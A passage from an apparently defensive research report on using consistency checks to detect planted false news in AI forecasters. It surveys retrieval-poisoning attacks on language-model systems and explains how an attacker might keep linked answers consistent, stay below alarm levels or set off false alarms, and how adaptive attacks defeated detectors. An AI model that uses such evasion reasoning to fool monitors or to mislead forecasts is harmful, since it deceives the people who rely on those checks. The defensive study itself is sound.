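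Zhang and Stadie counted a run of the AIA Forecaster as exposed if any of its ten agents found the article, so the article may have affected only some of the agents in the 88% of runs that were exposed. If the agents searched independently, the 88% figure implies that each had only a 19% chance of finding the article, or about two agents out of ten. The real share is probably higher, because the agents' searches resemble one another.

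If only some agents find the article, it can affect the two questions by different amounts, even when both count as exposed. Suppose ten agents answer each question, and each gives a strike a 70% chance if it has read the false report and 20% otherwise. If four agents read the report when answering the strike question, the average forecast is 40%. If only one reads it when answering the no-strike question, the average forecast is 75%. The two forecasts add up to 115%, and the arbitrage metric is about 0.026, which fails the check but is well below o1-mini's clean average.

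Systems that combine many forecasts may have less background noise, which would make a small contradiction easier to see. When Zhang and Stadie reran a clean forecaster that combined eight runs, 9% of its decisions changed, compared with 18% for a single run. They didn't measure how this affected contradictions between linked questions, so it's unclear whether the lower noise makes up for the weaker signal.

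### Asking whether the reported event is real

If a forecaster applies a false report consistently, its mistake is in how likely it thinks the report is to be true. The expected-evidence check compares a forecast with a weighted average of two conditional forecasts, one assuming a second event happens and one assuming it doesn't. The check can test for this mistake, but only if the second event is the right one.

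The check detects very little when the second event is unrelated or weakly related to the first. In the tram example, suppose the false report raises the probability of a strike to 70% and both conditional forecasts rise correctly, to 86.2% if the head of the company resigns and 66.9% if not. The probability of a resignation should then rise from 10% to 16.25%. If the search for the resignation forecast misses the report and that forecast stays at 10%, the weighted average of the conditional forecasts is still 68.8%, only 1.2 points below the 70% forecast.

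The check is much more sensitive if the second event is the one in the article. For the strike report, this means asking three further questions: how likely it is that the vote took place, how likely a strike is if it did, and how likely a strike is if it didn't. Suppose the conditional forecasts are 75% and 15%. A strike forecast of 70% is coherent only if the forecaster gives the vote a probability of

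(70 − 15) / (75 − 15) ≈ 92%.

If the forecaster gives 40% when asked directly, the weighted average is 40% × 75% + 60% × 15% = 39%. Its strike forecast is therefore 31 points higher than its own view of the evidence implies.

Zhang and Stadie's tests give some reason to expect such a gap. The models almost never questioned a fabricated event while forecasting, but they flagged 98% of the fabricated passages when asked about them directly. Even when a model mentions doubts, they may not affect its forecast. When it read two fabricated articles supporting opposite outcomes, 83% of its 614 explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction of the forecast.

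The result would depend on how someone asked about the vote. If they asked an ordinary forecasting question, the system would search for news of the vote and probably find the planted article again. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor replaced the agents' average in 15 of 180 attacked runs. Eleven of those changes moved the forecast towards the false article, and in all 11 the supervisor's searches had returned that article. A forecaster that took the planted article as confirmation and gave the vote a 92% chance would pass the check. A detector could avoid this by showing the model the article alone and asking whether it is genuine, as Zhang and Stadie did.

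The problem with that approach is that models flag many genuine articles as fabricated. Zhang and Stadie asked for a yes or no, so suppose every "fabricated" answer produces a contradiction. If attackers target 1% of 10,000 forecasts and each forecast rests on one article, the check flags 98 attacks and about 4,500 clean forecasts. Attacks account for about 2% of alarms, hardly better than with o1-mini's negation check. That share is about 4% for GLM-5.3 Flash, which flagged the fewest genuine passages, and 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged the most.

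Checking whether the doubtful event changed the forecast could help. An article that the model distrusts and ignores should cause no contradiction. In the stock experiments, fabricated articles changed 64% of decisions and recent genuine ones changed 22%. The three models used for most of the tests flagged 99.7% of the fabricated articles and 47% of the recent genuine ones. If flagging an article and being influenced by it were independent, about 64% of attacked forecasts and 10% of clean ones would raise an alarm. Attacks would then make up about 6% of alarms. This estimate is rough because a model may be more suspicious of the articles that would change its forecast.

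Asking the models how probable the reported event is might separate false articles from the genuine ones they flagged better than asking for a yes or no. The models could usually pick out a false passage when they knew exactly one was false, so they may have been more suspicious of false articles than of the genuine ones they flagged. If so, a detector could limit its alarms to events that the model considered very improbable. Breaking news would remain difficult, because the models flagged recent genuine articles more often than genuine passages overall. The check would also miss many real articles with one altered fact, because the models usually accepted those as genuine. They would probably give the altered event a high probability, and the forecast would agree with it.

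## Can an attacker keep the linked answers consistent?

An attacker can probably keep many linked answers roughly consistent, sometimes without trying, because one false report may affect the answers to every linked question. If it misses some, the attacker can plant more articles aimed at those questions, or accept a shift too small to trigger an alarm. Experiments on question-answering systems and automated fact-checkers show that planted text can change several related answers at once, but they didn't measure whether the false answers agreed with one another.

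### One false claim behind several answers

An attacker might pass a consistency check without knowing about it. For example, the obvious way to raise the forecast for a tram strike is to invent a strike vote, which could also shift the answers to linked questions to match.

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far one false claim can spread. In GraphRAG, a language model reads a collection of documents in advance and turns it into a network of facts, which the system then uses to answer questions. Some questions depend on the same fact. For example, how to detect a piece of malware and how to counter it both depend on the technique the malware uses, so a false claim about the technique can make both answers wrong.

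Liang and colleagues compared this approach with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that writes separate text for each question. They used four sets of about 300 questions. The table shows the share of questions the system answered wrongly.

| Subject | Separate text for each question | Shared false claims | Questions affected per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 58% | 89% | 3.4 |
| Geography | 59% | 76% | 3.4 |
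| Medicine | 59% | 76% | 3.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 68% | 96% | 2.3 |

When GPT-4o wrote the planted text, the shared attack needed 16% to 32% less of it per question. The false claims appeared in the system's reasoning on 81% to 96% of the questions, so most of the wrong answers probably had a common source. Adding text about related facts that supported the false claim improved the attack's success by 40% to 60% compared with stating the claim alone.

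These figures count any wrong answer as a success, but an attacker who wants consistent answers needs a specific wrong answer to each question. When Liang and colleagues required specific wrong answers, the attack still succeeded on 74% to 95% of questions, but most of the saving in text disappeared. The attack used 12% to 13% more text than PoisonedRAG on two of the question sets and 5% to 7% less on the other two.

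GraphRAG is also more exposed to a false claim shared across questions than a typical retrieval-based forecaster, which searches again for each question. GraphRAG builds one network before any question arrives, so a false claim that enters it is available for every question.

Liang and colleagues also tried to detect the attack by asking each question three times, with more randomness than usual, and having a language model compare the reasoning behind the answers. This stopped roughly 10% of attacks on the geography and medicine questions and was ineffective on cybersecurity. All three runs used the same retrieved text, so the test could only catch an attack if the model's reasoning about that text varied between runs. The result is therefore only weak evidence about linked questions, which have separate searches.

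### Covering the questions that the first article misses

An attacker who expects gaps can publish several articles, but repeating the same story doesn't help much. In Zhang and Stadie's stock experiments, four articles that covered one invented event from different angles (earnings, a competitor, the share price and the wider economy) raised exposure from 25% to 59%. Four articles from the same angle left it at 25%. With the varied articles, the share of opposed forecasts that reversed rose from 26% to 42%, but with only 44 questions, the increase could be due to chance.

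The differently framed articles shared no more words with the question than the original did, so they weren't just better keyword matches. Zhang and Stadie explain that a search may approach a stock question from several angles, so a varied set of articles is more likely to include one that fits. The same variety might help an attacker reach linked questions, since an article about the effect on a competitor could turn up in a search about that competitor. Zhang and Stadie tested the articles only on the original question.

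They tested a defence called partitioned retrieval, in which searches can't share results. They split the news archive into eight parts, made a separate forecast from each and took the median. One invented article reached 14% of these forecasts, and four differently framed ones reached 36%. The reversal rate rose from 15% to 38%. Genuine articles with one fact changed needed 16 copies to reach 67% of the forecasts. An attacker would find linked questions easier to cover, because their searches normally use the same archive and one article could reach them all.

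*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to an attack on linked questions. The targets were two fact-checking systems, DEFAME and InFact, which break a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the findings into a verdict. One example claim is that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. Planted text that repeats the claim doesn't answer where the story first appeared, and a search on that question leads to a satirical website.

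Fact2Fiction tries to close such gaps. A language model guesses the smaller questions and chooses a false answer to each before writing any evidence. The attack includes this planning step because answers invented separately might contradict each other and weaken the deception. The paper compares the attack with PoisonedRAG on claims that each system had originally judged correctly. The table shows how often the attacks reversed a verdict, including on a simpler system that doesn't break claims up.

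| System | Planted passages per 100 genuine ones | PoisonedRAG | Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 1 | 34% | 42% |
| DEFAME | 8 | 42% | 64% |
| InFact | 1 | 36% | 46% |
| InFact | 8 | 45% | 60% |
| No smaller questions | 1 | 42% | 43% |
| No smaller questions | 8 | 57% | 66% |

Each claim had an average of 823 genuine pieces of evidence, so the smaller budget was about eight short passages. At that budget, covering the smaller questions barely raised the attack's success rate against the system that didn't ask them, but raised it by 9 to 10 percentage points against the two that did. Asking several questions therefore gave some protection against an attack aimed only at the main claim, but much of it disappeared when the attacker prepared for those questions. Fact2Fiction also needed only an eighth to a sixteenth as much text as PoisonedRAG to reach a similar success rate.

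But Fact2Fiction relied on information that an attacker on a forecaster may not have. It used the fact-checker's explanation of the original verdict to concentrate evidence on the questions that had mattered most. Spreading the smaller budget evenly across the questions reduced success to 35% on DEFAME and 34% on InFact, about the same as PoisonedRAG. At the larger budget, an even split achieved 60% and 57%. An attacker who doesn't know which questions matter can therefore compensate with more articles, but a small number may not be enough.

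He and colleagues didn't check whether the answers to the smaller questions agreed, but there is a hint that some conflicted. At the smaller budget, a further 13% of DEFAME's verdicts and 19% of InFact's became wrong without reversing, which means the system reported either conflicting evidence or too little. The published figures don't separate the two, and some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

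A system that plans its own research may help an attacker keep its linked answers consistent. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked research agents, which plan a series of searches and write a long report. They planted five documents for each of 25 research questions, each supplying one step of a shared argument. When an agent found one of these documents early, it tended to plan further searches that led to the others.

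Pan and colleagues measured the damage as the share of a report's claims that matched the planted ones, giving more weight to claims about causes and claims that framed the topic. The average was 26% when the planted documents competed with real web pages. It was 35% for reports forecasting trends and 14% for comparisons of methods. Isolated planted documents had little effect. In a test on ten questions, reminding the agent of the original question whenever it planned a new search cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3%. Agents in the AIA Forecaster also choose searches based on earlier results, so a planted article might steer them similarly. However, their output is a probability, and this score can't be converted into one.

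### What coverage costs

Writing extra articles is cheap. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on fact-checkers that targets one claim at a time. Each successful passage cost an average of 1.3 cents in language-model fees. A passage succeeded if it fooled the attacker's own test system, which happened within five attempts for 65 of 100 claims. At that price, ten articles for ten linked questions would cost 13 cents, excluding the cost of publishing them and getting them into a news index, which is likely to be far higher.

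Getting the model to read an article doesn't guarantee the answer the attacker wants, either. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave language models ten passages at a time, including six false ones that all supported the same wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B gave that wrong answer to 21% of 2,982 questions and the correct answer to 19%. On the rest, it declined to answer or gave some other answer.

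On a subset of 500 questions in Lee and Kim's experiment, the model gave the attacker's answer 23% of the time when the six false passages had different wording, but only 4% when they were near-copies. Rewording did little to help Zhang and Stadie's articles get found, so it may matter more once the model is reading them. Lee and Kim used open-ended questions and included passages supporting the correct answer, so a forecaster choosing between yes and no could be easier to mislead. Even if an attacker gets false passages to the model for every linked question, the model may give the attacker's answer on some and only become less accurate on others, which would leave contradictions between its answers.

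### Staying below the alarm

The attacker only needs to keep the consistency violation below the level that triggers an alarm, and that level can't be very low if clean forecasts often contradict each other. The average clean violation on o1-mini's negation checks was 0.07 by the arbitrage metric, so suppose a detector for that model sounds an alarm above 0.07.

If the answers to a question and its negation both start at 50%, and the planted article changes only the first answer, to p, the violation is

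V = −2 log( (√p + √(1 − p)) / √2 ).

At p = 0.75, V is 0.069. The attacker can therefore raise the forecast by 25 points without triggering the alarm, even though the other answer hasn't changed. The table gives the highest forecast that would go undetected from other starting points, rounded down. Paleka and colleagues used the stricter level of 0.01 as their pass mark.

| Clean forecast | Alarm above 0.01 | Alarm above 0.07 |
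|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 28% | 44% |
| 50% | 59% | 75% |
| 80% | 87% | 96% |

Lu and Zhang measured average shifts of 13 points for one false article, 22 for five and 27 for ten. From a clean forecast of 20% or 50%, the first two shifts would stay under the higher alarm level, and the third would just exceed it. All three would trigger the alarm at the lower level, but so would more than half of o1-mini's clean forecasts.

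An attacker would struggle to keep the shift deliberately small enough to avoid the alarm, because the attacker in these experiments can't see the forecast and the shift on a single question can be far from the average. The five articles about Tether, for example, raised that forecast by 80 points. Planting fewer articles gives only rough control over the shift. An attacker who could query the service, as in the fact-checking experiment, would have a better chance of getting the size of the shift right.

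Partial coverage lets the attacker move the original forecast further before V reaches 0.07. If the answer to the negated question falls from 50% to 35%, the original forecast can rise to about 87%. Under Lu and Zhang's averages for five articles, a pair that started at 20% and 80% would add up to about 112%, but V would be only 0.015.

Existing contradictions may also help the attacker. If the clean forecasts for a strike and for no strike are both 40%, a false report that raises the first to 60% makes the pair perfectly consistent. The strike forecast could reach 83% before triggering the alarm at 0.07. If both clean forecasts are 60%, the strike forecast could rise only to about 66%. The attacker can't tell which case applies, but gaps of about this size were typical in the system that Yuan and colleagues tested.

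### Questions the attacker can't prepare for

The defender has an advantage because the attacker must publish before the forecaster searches, while the defender can write the linked questions afterwards, keep them secret and choose a few at random. Six of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues use combine the original event with one other event. Ten related events would give the defender 60 such checks to choose from, plus 90 double conditional checks, which use two other events where the order matters.

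The attacker only has to prepare for linked questions whose answers should change but don't, either because the model's searches miss the original article or because the model reads it and fails to adjust. For some of the other questions, the model finds the article and adjusts its answer without further help from the attacker. The rest have answers that shouldn't change, such as the chance of a resignation if there is a strike.

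Suppose there are 100 possible linked questions, and the attack leaves a detectable contradiction on ten of them. A detector that asks five at random has a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten, and one that asks 20 has a 90% chance. But every extra question can also cause a false alarm. If each check has an independent 6% chance of failing without an attack, and any failure triggers an alarm, the results would be:

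| Linked questions asked | Attacked forecasts that raise an alarm | Clean forecasts that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 27% |
| 20 | 97% | 71% |

Random questions therefore catch more attacks, but they don't solve the problem of noisy forecasts. A detector could require several failed checks before it flags a forecaster, but then an attacker could leave a few inconsistencies without being caught.

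Keeping the questions secret also helps only if they are hard to guess. The Fact2Fiction attack had no access to the fact-checkers' smaller questions and prepared its evidence before they searched, yet it outperformed the attack aimed at the main claim. In the main experiments, the same language model generated the attack's guesses and ran the fact-checkers, which may have made guessing easier, but He and colleagues report that Fact2Fiction also worked with other models.

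Keeping only the wording secret would do little to stop an attacker. When He and colleagues reworded the claims after planting the evidence, the attack's success rate at the smaller budget fell from 42% to 39% on DEFAME and from 46% to 39% on InFact. Rewording reduced the success rate of Liang and colleagues' attack by at most 3 points.

A good secret question needs a second event that leads the search to different results but is still likely if the first event happens. The resignation question scored only 0.033 in the tram example because a resignation is unlikely even if there is a strike. Suppose the second event is the company hiring replacement buses, which has a 90% chance of happening if there is a strike. The clean forecast that both events happen is 18%, but a false strike forecast of 70% implies 63%. If the forecaster still answers 18%, the score is 0.24, close to the 0.29 from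 the negation check. However, the question still mentions the strike, so its search may find the false report.

### Setting off alarms on purpose

A consistency check could also give an attacker a way to discredit true news. This is an argument from how the check works, not an experimental finding. Suppose the tram drivers have voted to strike, and the forecaster correctly raises its forecast of a strike from 20% to 70%. An attacker then plants a false report of a pay deal, which the forecaster sees only when answering the no-strike question, so that answer stays at 80%. These are the same two answers as in the original attack, so the score is again 0.29. If the forecaster responds to the alarm by discarding its newest evidence, its forecast of a strike returns to 20% despite the real vote.

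Zhang and Stadie's experiment with two opposing articles suggests how planted evidence could make linked answers inconsistent. When a single-search forecaster read one fabricated article, its forecast followed that article's direction 86% of the time. When it also read a fabricated article arguing the opposite, the figure fell to 44%, but the forecasts stayed confident. Only 31% were too small to act on, compared with 68% of clean forecasts. If this also happened on linked questions, the forecaster could follow one article on some questions and the other article on the rest.

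Setting off the alarm on purpose may be easier than hiding an attack, because one failed check is enough. But the saboteur has to change the answer to one question without the linked answers changing to match. This is hard with negations and paraphrases, even though the saboteur can easily predict that the defender will use them. The answer to a more distantly related question would be easier to change separately, but if the defender keeps that question secret, the saboteur has to guess it.

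The damage would also depend on how many false alarms the detector already raised. In the earlier example, with 10,000 questions and o1-mini's failure rate, there were 5,742, so another 100 would make little difference. If only 1% of clean forecasts failed, there would be 99, and the saboteur's 100 would roughly double the total.

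## Have inconsistency checks exposed manipulation in other systems?

Contradictions between prices have helped expose manipulation in prediction markets, mainly when the manipulator controlled only one of the prices that should have matched. In studies of question-answering systems and image classifiers, however, attackers often got past a consistency check by planting enough agreeing evidence or by preparing for the check.

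### Two exchanges and one election

Contracts on the same event should have the same price on every exchange, just as two wordings of a question should get the same forecast. In the last months of the 2012 US presidential race, a contract on Barack Obama's re-election cost 5 to 10 percentage points more on the Betfair exchange than on its rival Intrade. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined every trade in Intrade's market and found that one account had placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the final two weeks. The account bought Romney contracts and sold Obama contracts throughout, and lost almost $7 million.

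On election day, Intrade had standing orders to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30% and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. For several hours these orders held Intrade's prices almost still, while Betfair's prices moved towards Obama. Filling the orders that stood at 7:30 pm would have taken more than $100,000, and other traders couldn't transfer money to the exchange quickly enough. The trader spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes to keep prices in place. When he stopped at about 9 pm, Intrade's Obama price jumped to Betfair's level.

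A consistency check within Intrade would probably have missed this. The trader was trading both contracts, so Romney at 30% and Obama at 70% still added up to 100%. The contradiction appeared only when Intrade's prices were compared with Betfair's, which were still moving freely. Rothschild and Sethi believe that having several exchanges made the outlier easy to spot, and they doubt that the trader achieved any political aim.

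The gap alone didn't prove manipulation, because there were ordinary reasons for it to persist. Anyone who wanted to profit from it had to deposit enough money on each exchange to cover a loss there, convert dollars to pounds, and possibly pay Betfair 2% to 5% of their winnings. The trader may also have sincerely thought Romney was underpriced. Romney was cheaper on Betfair, but US residents had difficulty using it. The bets could also have been a hedge against share prices rising if Romney won, but that explanation is weaker because the stock index rose slightly when Obama won. Rothschild and Sethi think it more plausible that the trader was trying to influence beliefs about the race, but they can't rule out a sincere bet. The price gap indicated where to look, but their case rests mostly on the order book and the account records.

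The gap was also small compared with a language model's usual inconsistencies. Prices of 70% and 75% for the same event score 0.003 on the arbitrage metric, and prices of 70% and 80% score 0.013. o1-mini averaged 0.06 to 0.07 on clean paraphrase checks, so a discrepancy like the one on Intrade would not stand out.

### Why markets have less noise

Consistency checks find fewer contradictions in markets because traders can earn money by removing them. Rothschild and Sethi identified 40 accounts that mainly did this within Intrade, and these made up 16% of trading in the two main contracts. The busiest account made a $61,871 profit from about 70,000 transactions, less than a dollar each, and reversed more than half of its bets within the same millisecond. Contradictions between contracts on the same exchange were therefore common, but software removed them almost at once.

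Traders can correct large distortions quickly too. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes a burst of selling on the TradeSports exchange in October 2004 that cut George W. Bush's chance of re-election from 54% to 10% within minutes. Rhode and Strumpf could no longer detect a statistically significant effect on the price three minutes after the selling stopped. If the seller had immediately bought the contracts back, he would have lost more than a tenth of his investment.

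A contradiction is weaker evidence of manipulation in an AI forecaster than in a market. Traders can profit by closing a gap between inconsistent prices, so a large gap that lasts for hours needs some explanation. Nobody earns anything by correcting a language model's answers, so contradictions remain even when no one has manipulated the model.

### Attacking one linked market or both

Rhode and Strumpf also ran an experiment that resembles the tests a forecaster would need. During the 2000 presidential campaign, the Iowa Electronic Markets offered two kinds of contract on the popular vote. One paid out if a candidate won the most votes, and the other paid according to the candidate's vote share. News that changed the expected vote should have moved both prices.

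They made eleven trades, about ten days apart, and used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which side to back, so the trades contained no information about the election. The eleven trades totalled $3,116, about 2% of all the money traded. Seven targeted one market and four targeted both.

When Rhode and Strumpf attacked only one market, the price in the other barely moved, so the two prices became inconsistent. Across all eleven trades, prices in the attacked markets rose by an average of 4% in the first half hour, lost half of that gain within two hours and returned to their starting point within twelve. When the trades targeted both markets, prices stayed about 2% too high for the first twelve hours and took about a day to recover.

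Rhode and Strumpf suggest that traders found the double attacks more believable, because someone with inside information would probably trade in both markets. If so, moving the linked prices together made the manipulation more convincing as well as less visible. But the comparison includes only four double attacks, and the estimates are imprecise. The effects of trades late in the campaign also took longer to fade, so attacking both markets may not explain the whole difference. The experiment can't show whether traders noticed the contradiction or just thought one price was wrong.

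The same two markets produced a much larger contradiction by accident. On election night, the television networks announced that Bush had won the Electoral College, and his winner contract rose to nearly $1. That contract depended on the popular vote, and prices in the vote-share market already implied that he was slightly behind. Traders had apparently misread the contract's rules, and the price didn't fully correct until the next day. A forecaster that misreads the resolution criteria of one linked question could produce the same false alarm.

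Neither study counts how many price gaps came from manipulation rather than ordinary causes. The nearest figure comes from New York's election betting markets between 1880 and 1944, where Rhode and Strumpf found accusations of deliberate price manipulation in the city's newspapers on about 2% of the days with reported odds. These were not confirmed cases or failed consistency checks. Still, if real manipulation were that rare, most alarms from a noisy check would be false.

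### When planted documents agree

A system that answers questions from retrieved documents can check whether the documents agree, whether its answer stays the same when a question is reworded, or whether its answers to logically linked questions are consistent. In the tram example, five articles might all report a strike vote. The forecaster might give the same probability whether the question says "strike" or "walk out", and its forecasts for a strike and no strike might add up to 100%. It could pass all three checks even if the vote never took place.

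Agreement among documents is the easiest of these for an attacker to fake. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) tested two defences, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, that look for answers supported by several passages. For each factual question, the system read five passages, including three they had planted that gave the same wrong answer in different words.

When only one planted passage reached the model, the defended systems gave the attacker's answer 23% of the time. This rose to 52% with two planted passages and 59% with three, which is about the same rate as a system with no defence. All three reached the model in 53% of runs. The planted passages were a tiny part of the collection but often made up most of what the model read, so the defences favoured them.

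Li and colleagues' own detector, CoordGuard, uses close agreement between passages as a sign of an attack. It looks for a group of passages that resemble both each other and the question, and removes them. This cut the attack's success rate from 58% to 17%, but it also reduced accuracy on unattacked questions from 33% to 19%, because genuine passages about the same event resemble each other too. In 80% of the unattacked cases where accuracy fell, the removed group contained the only passages supporting the correct answer.

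CoordGuard removed passages from 90% of clean questions. A more selective version intervened on 10% of clean questions and 51% of attacked ones. If attackers targeted 1% of questions, about 5% of its interventions would be on attacked questions. Detection could be harder still in forecasting, because many outlets report the same breaking news and their articles would look coordinated.

The defense is also weak against a single planted article, since one article can't form a group by itself. When the question and genuine passages were held fixed, attacks on the version that always removes a group succeeded 21% of the time with one planted passage and 7% to 8% with two or three. In Zhang and Stadie's study, a single article reversed most of the forecasts that contradicted it.

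Li and colleagues tested an attacker who chose passages that looked less coordinated to the detector. The attack's success rate rose only from 18% to 22% against the version that always removes a group. It reached about 50% against the most selective version, because the detector intervened on 13% of the attacked questions instead of 33%. They did not test an attacker who could tune the passages against the complete system.

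### When different wordings agree

*CQC-RAG* (Sun, Liu and Shao, 2026) is closer to a paraphrase check on forecasts. It uses a language model to reword a question four times, ranks the same pool of documents separately for each wording, and produces five candidate answers with supporting quotations. A second model rates how well each quotation supports its answer under all five wordings. The system chooses the answer with the highest average rating after subtracting a penalty for variation in the ratings.

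The expectation is that a correct answer will keep a high rating under every wording, while an answer based on irrelevant text will not. A planted article could break this pattern, because it can state a false answer clearly enough to earn a high rating every time. If the average rating is μ, the score is

μ − 0.5 × μ × variance.

Suppose a false answer gets 0.95 under all five wordings, so its variance is zero and its score is 0.95. If the correct answer gets 0.9 under three wordings and 0.6 under two, its average is 0.78 and its score is about 0.77. The system would choose the false answer because it is more consistent and has a higher average.

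Sun and colleagues tested their system on noisy documents, not against an attacker. Even on these documents, comparing ratings across wordings contributed little. Removing that comparison lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 0.8 percentage points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by 1.5 points on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Removing the requirement to quote evidence before answering lowered it by 15.9 and 8.6 points. Each comparison comes from one run, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

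The shared document pool is another limit, because a planted article that enters it is available to every wording of the question. A forecaster that searches separately for each wording might miss the article on some, which would give a paraphrase check a difference between forecasts to detect.

### Looking for evidence about a premise

Another approach is to search for evidence that would settle a disagreement. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) describes a system that lists competing answers, finds an unresolved claim that would distinguish them, and searches for evidence about that claim. In the tram dispute, it might look for the union's official record of the strike ballot instead of searching again for whether the drivers will strike.

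The 48 cases used to test Socrates-RAG were fictional, so the model couldn't answer from memory. Each began with several coordinated pages supporting a false answer. The system had at most two searches to find an official record that could lead to the truth. Socrates-RAG answered 45 cases correctly, compared with 38 when the same model wrote ordinary search queries.

The whole improvement came from cases that needed two searches. Socrates-RAG and ordinary searching both solved all 24 cases in which one record contained the answer. In the other 24, the first record revealed an archive or rule that the system had to use in its second search. Socrates-RAG solved 21 of these and ordinary searching solved 14. RobustRAG gave a wrong answer in all 48 cases. It could use only the original documents, and comparing them could not have recovered the missing record.

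The test favours this approach because the decisive record always existed and the attackers hadn't adapted their pages to the new searches. A forecaster may have no such record, especially when an article makes a claim about private negotiations. Zhao and colleagues also used only one language model, and Socrates-RAG generated nearly twice as much text as ordinary searching. Socrates-RAG's success still supports checking whether a reported event happened, provided the search reaches a source other than the planted article. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor moved a forecast towards a false article after its extra searches returned that same article.

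None of these three systems tests whether answers to logically linked questions fit together, and neither did the experiments on GraphRAG and automated fact-checkers.

### Image detectors that attackers learned to pass

Researchers tried a similar idea on image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. An attacker can make a classifier choose the wrong label by changing an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed running the classifier on the original image and on simplified copies, for example with fewer colours or some blurring. The predictions usually stayed similar for an ordinary image but often changed for a manipulated one, so the method flagged images whose predictions differed greatly.

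This worked much less well when the attacker prepared for it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that an attacker could find small changes to an image that kept the false label even after the image was simplified. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* defeated ten detectors of various kinds by making evasion of the detector one of the attack's goals.

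Later researchers knew about this problem but often tested for it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues overcame thirteen published defences, even though the original papers had tried to test against attackers who knew the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found a similar pattern with language models when it tested twelve defences against prompt injection and against prompts designed to bypass safety training. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

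Forecasters may be harder to attack this way. Many of the image attackers could calculate how each small change would affect both the classifier and the detector, then adjust the image until it passed. Someone planting news articles gets no such feedback and can't control which other documents the forecaster reads with them. The image results therefore don't establish that a consistency check on forecasts would fail, but they show why it needs to be tested against attackers who try to evade it.

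### What carries over to forecasters

A consistency check is most useful when the attacker can't easily influence both answers. In 2012, comparing Intrade's prices with Betfair's met this condition better than comparing two contracts on Intrade. A forecaster that answers linked questions from one news index is closer to the second case, because one planted article can affect both answers. Using a different index for each answer would help only if the article hadn't spread to both, and the different sources would also cause disagreements unrelated to manipulation.

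The check also has to work against an attacker who expects it. Li and colleagues tested this in a limited way, but CQC-RAG and Socrates-RAG have not been tested against an attacker who adapts to them. For forecasters, no one has run even the simpler experiment, in which the attacker doesn't know that anyone will ask the linked questions.

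## How would a detector be set up, and what should follow an alarm?

A forecasting service could build a detector by asking each linked question several times, averaging the answers and comparing any contradiction with those in its own past forecasts. After an alarm, the service should examine the documents more closely. It should not repair the probabilities automatically, because that spreads part of the false shift to answers the planted article never affected. The detection rates below are calculated from published measurements of noise and shifts, not measured in tests.

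### Setting up the checks

For the tram strike, a small set could contain four questions: the original, its negation, whether the company will hire replacement buses if there is a strike, and whether there will be both a strike and replacement buses. These allow a negation check and a conditional check. The service should draw the second event, here the hiring of replacement buses, at random from a private list of events that a strike would make likely.

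The forecaster sees each linked question alone, so Paleka and colleagues instructed their question-writing model to include every relevant detail of both original questions in the combined one. They also instructed it to avoid the form "Will P happen or will Q happen?", which sounds like a request to pick one of the two. A second model call then checks that the logical link is exact. As a safeguard for training, they suggest an adversarial agent that writes checks the forecaster is likely to fail. A detector shouldn't use such an agent, because the agent would select questions on which clean forecasts fail too.

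Each question needs its own search. A service could save money by reusing the articles it found for the original question, but a planted article would then affect every answer, removing the most likely source of a contradiction. The service should also keep a list of the documents used in each run, because it will need them after an alarm.

The next step is to repeat every forecast and average the answers to each question before calculating the violation. The arbitrage metric is never negative, so random errors don't cancel out if the scores are averaged instead. Suppose a forecaster's answers are coherent on average, but the sum of its probabilities for a question and its negation varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. For probabilities near 50%, the metric then averages about 0.006, however many scores are included. Averaging four answers to each question first lowers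 it to about 0.0014.

Finally, the service compares the violation with its own record of past violations. An alarm level that only 5% of past violations exceeded would produce about 5% false alarms on similar questions, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.01 would flag more than half of o1-mini's clean negation pairs. The service needs a separate alarm level for each kind of check and each kind of question.

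A stricter alarm level needs a long history, because few past sets lie above it. Out of 1,000 sets, only ten lie above a 1% level. If attackers had already manipulated 1% of the sets unnoticed, most of those ten could be attacks, and the level would be too high to catch similar ones.

### Counting the model calls

The cost depends mostly on how many model calls each forecast takes. Zhang and Stadie's simplest forecaster makes one call after its search. Lu and Zhang's forecaster makes up to 36: one to write search queries, 20 to rate articles, up to ten to summarise them and five to forecast.

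| What the service runs | One-call forecaster | Lu and Zhang's forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast, no checks | 1 | 36 |
| Negation check, one run per question | 4 | 74 |
| Four-question set, four runs per question | 22 | 582 |
| All ten checks, one run per question | 49 | 784 |
| All ten checks, four runs per question | 112 | 3,052 |

Paleka and colleagues counted the 49 calls, of which 21 were forecasts and 28 were to write the questions. The other totals are calculated from the published designs. The negation and four-question rows include one call to write each linked question and one to verify it.

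Systems with many agents need far more searches. One forecast from the AIA Forecaster can involve 63 searches, six for each of its ten agents and three for the supervisor. Running the four-question set four times would take up to 1,008 searches.

### How large a shift could the detector catch?

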